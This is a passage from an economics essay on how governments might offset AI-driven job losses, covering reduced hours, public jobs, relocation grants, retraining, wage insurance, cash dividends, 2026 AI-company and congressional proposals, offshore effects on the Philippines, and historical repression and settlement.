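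Past experience with shorter working weeks is discouraging. Hunt (1999) found that when German industries shortened their standard week from the mid-1980s, hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay roughly level, and employment did not clearly rise. Crépon and Kramarz (2002) found that France's 1982 cut from 40 hours to 39 raised job losses among affected workers by 2% to 4%.

Earlier retirement has a mixed record too. Countries where people retire young do not generally have more jobs for young people. But after Italy abruptly raised its pension age in 2011, Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen found that firms hired fewer young people when more of their older employees had to stay on. The findings probably differ because of timing, since a firm can't quickly reorganize around staff it expected to lose. With AI the problem is that employers have stopped hiring beginners, and a retiring manager's salary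 might pay for software instead of a trainee.

Governments could also slow the adoption of AI. The economists Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies are in an automation race that none of them can stop alone, even when it hurts them all, and they propose a tax on automation. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, proposes letting companies avoid such a tax by giving staff a four-day week at full pay. Slower adoption keeps people in work without requiring the government to pay them benefits, but it delays cheaper goods and services, and companies in other countries may keep automating.

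Public employment is the only substitute that could supply everything emigration did. It pays people, reduces competition for private jobs and gives other workers a fallback. The best evidence comes from India, whose rural employment scheme promised each household up to 100 days of paid work a year. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that made the scheme pay more reliably. Officials introduced it in random order across districts with about 20 million people. Poor households' earnings rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private employers had to pay more. Returns to land fell, just as emigration had lowered Irish rents.

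The Indian employers were mostly farmers who still needed labourers. A law firm whose software does the work of its paralegals would have no reason to outbid a public scheme for them. The scheme would still support the paralegals, but it would do much less for the wages of anyone who kept a job.

### A reason not to fear dismissal

The labourer in the earlier example earns 10 a week and has a one-in-five chance of losing his job if he joins a union. The table shows what joining costs him on average, depending on what he can fall back on if he loses the job. The negative income tax pays him 5 a week, minus half of whatever he earns.

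| Fallback | Income in his job | Income if dismissed | Expected weekly cost of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual work at 4 | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Casual work plus a payment of 3 to everyone | 13 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Casual work plus the negative income tax | 10 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Public job at 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Prepaid ticket to America, worth 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.2 |

A basic income doesn't change how much he loses by joining, because he receives it whether or not he keeps the job. It still helps, because living on 7 is much less frightening than living on 4, and he would keep receiving it during a strike. But targeted support and public jobs come closer to what a brother in Chicago provided, because they narrow the gap between having a job and losing it.

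Relocation grants imitate emigration most directly. Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak (2014) offered poor households in rural Bangladesh $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, if someone would leave to look for work in the hungry season before harvest. The offer led 22% of households to send a migrant, and their families ate better. Many migrants went again in later years without a grant. But the program no longer increased migration when a charity expanded it, and grants help only if there are jobs elsewhere.

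Retraining can work, but results vary. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of American programs that train people for particular industries with vacancies, and found that earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programs screen their applicants, so less motivated people might gain less. For workers who had lost jobs to imports, Hyman (2018) estimated that access to a federal program of training and longer benefits added about $50,000 to earnings over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Access also made people in the worst-hit regions more likely to move to places with better jobs, which few Americans hurt by Chinese imports otherwise did. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

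Older workers, such as a 50-year-old paralegal, may do better with wage insurance than with two years at college. The insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared Americans just old enough to qualify with others just too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, apparently enough for the program to pay for itself.

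Unconditional cash has had modest effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. The larger payment cut the share of people in the labor force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. So cash would make labor only a little scarcer and would not lead most people to stop working.

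Alaska comes closest to paying citizens as owners. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is too small to give anyone much freedom to leave a bad employer.

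### What was on offer by late 2026

The companies building AI proposed much of this themselves. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI called for taxes on automated labor, safety nets that expand automatically and a public wealth fund partly seeded by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reports that the paper also backed higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

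Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and rewards for firms that keep their staff. At 10%, it recommends expanding unemployment insurance and adding help for particular industries. At unprecedented levels, it suggests new taxes to pay for basic income or public shareholdings, though Anthropic says it is less certain about the answers there. The company pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship program, not for benefits.

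Google DeepMind economists compare the options more systematically in two papers, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies partly by whether they give people agency as well as income, which is the difference between a public job and a basic income in the labourer's case. The longer paper assesses 24 measures and favors a negative income tax as the central one. An automated system of several agents scored the measures, so the ranking is a structured judgment, not evidence from trials.

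In Congress, Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders introduced several proposals.

- Sanders's bill would give the public half of the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimated value of $7 trillion and a first dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 a year for each person.
- Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens (units of text) they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care, and that the tax rate would rise with unemployment.
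- Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, against up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.
- Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution calls for a federal job guarantee paying at least $25 an hour, as Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) reports.

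CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* notes that many other bills focus on training. Any bills that Congress has not passed by January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Less ambitious programs already exist. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, and the European Union has a fund that helps retrain workers after large layoffs, including those caused by automation.

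A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. If 14 million Americans, about 9% of the workforce, lost their jobs, the same money would give each of them about $25,000 a year. Employing all of them in public jobs at $25 an hour, or $52,000 a year each, would cost about $730 billion a year in wages, plus materials and managers.

Wyden's threshold is more than twice the November 2026 unemployment rate. Young people who never find a first job usually have no earnings record to base a claim on. Casar's bill would tax companies that run freely available models if they use them to cut workforce costs, but it would be hard to prove that a firm decided not to hire someone because of AI.

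People disagree less than one might expect about who should pay. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, and that President Trump talked of AI companies "giving back" to the public. A poll reported in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) found that most Americans wanted AI firms to hand over half their stock.

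Zuckerman suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it slowed the industry down. Taxing the industry has a similar drawback, but a government can raise other taxes more easily than it can sell trillions of dollars of shares.

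Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, thinks the problem is simpler. Most people at any time are children, pensioners, carers or others without jobs, and rich countries already know how to support them. Higher productivity makes that easier to afford. He is right about this last point, but only for a country that can tax the people who receive the gains.

### When the profits arise abroad

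Suppose an American insurer pays a firm in Manila $10 million a year to answer customers' calls, then replaces it with an AI service that costs $3 million. The Philippines loses $10 million in exports and the wages those exports funded. The AI company gains $3 million in sales and the insurer saves $7 million, both in the United States. A tax like Casar's would collect money from the AI company and spend it on jobs for Americans. The Philippine government could tax AI services sold in the Philippines, but this one is sold in the United States.

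Call centres and similar offices employed about 1.8 million Filipinos in 2024, so this is a sizeable problem. Anthropic's framework covers only the United States, though the company hopes to discuss the same questions with other governments. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, through which the state would invest in AI and share the returns. Any country can buy shares in foreign companies, but a poor one would have to give up something else to afford them.

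Emigration has an advantage over national welfare programs because remittances bring in money from other countries. Filipinos abroad already send home more than $30 billion a year. For workers in poorer countries, visas for care and construction jobs may be worth more than any benefit their own government could pay.

### Force, and land taken from others

Governments have often met discontent with force, sometimes combined with benefits. In 1878 the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist meetings and newspapers, and in the 1880s he introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age. More than a million Germans emigrated that decade. The socialists still raised their share of the vote from 8% in 1878 to 20% in 1890, when the ban lapsed. Germany had no revolution in those years, but repression, welfare and emigration together did not stop workers from organizing.

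Britain used forced emigration as a punishment, and in Melander and Miotto's records, courts sent about a fifth of the people charged between 1828 and 1840 to penal colonies. Greif and Iyigun found no clear effect of law enforcement spending on food riots, although they lacked figures for many counties.

Repression may work better in dictatorships. Ponticelli and Voth found that budget cuts led to unrest only in democracies, perhaps because people in dictatorships were too frightened to protest, or because foreign newspapers missed their protests. AI could widen the difference. Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that places that bought more had less unrest afterwards. A government that can prevent protest this cheaply has less reason to pay for benefits.

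Some governments tried to replace emigration with settlement in conquered territory. The United States stopped admitting Japanese immigrants in 1924, and Brazil restricted them in 1934. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1936 the government planned to settle a million farming families there within twenty years. Only about 300,000 people went. Mussolini, who had discouraged emigration, presented Ethiopia and Libya as places for Italians to settle, and in 1938 his government shipped 20,000 colonists to Libya in a single convoy. Both governments also had strategic reasons to expand, so surplus labor was at most part of the cause.

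War can also serve as a distraction. On 30 March 1982 Argentina's unions led a large demonstration against the military government and its economic policies. Three days later the army invaded the Falkland Islands, and crowds cheered in the same square in Buenos Aires. The generals had been planning the invasion for months, so the protest did not cause it but may have hastened it. Argentina surrendered in June, and an elected president replaced the generals the following year.
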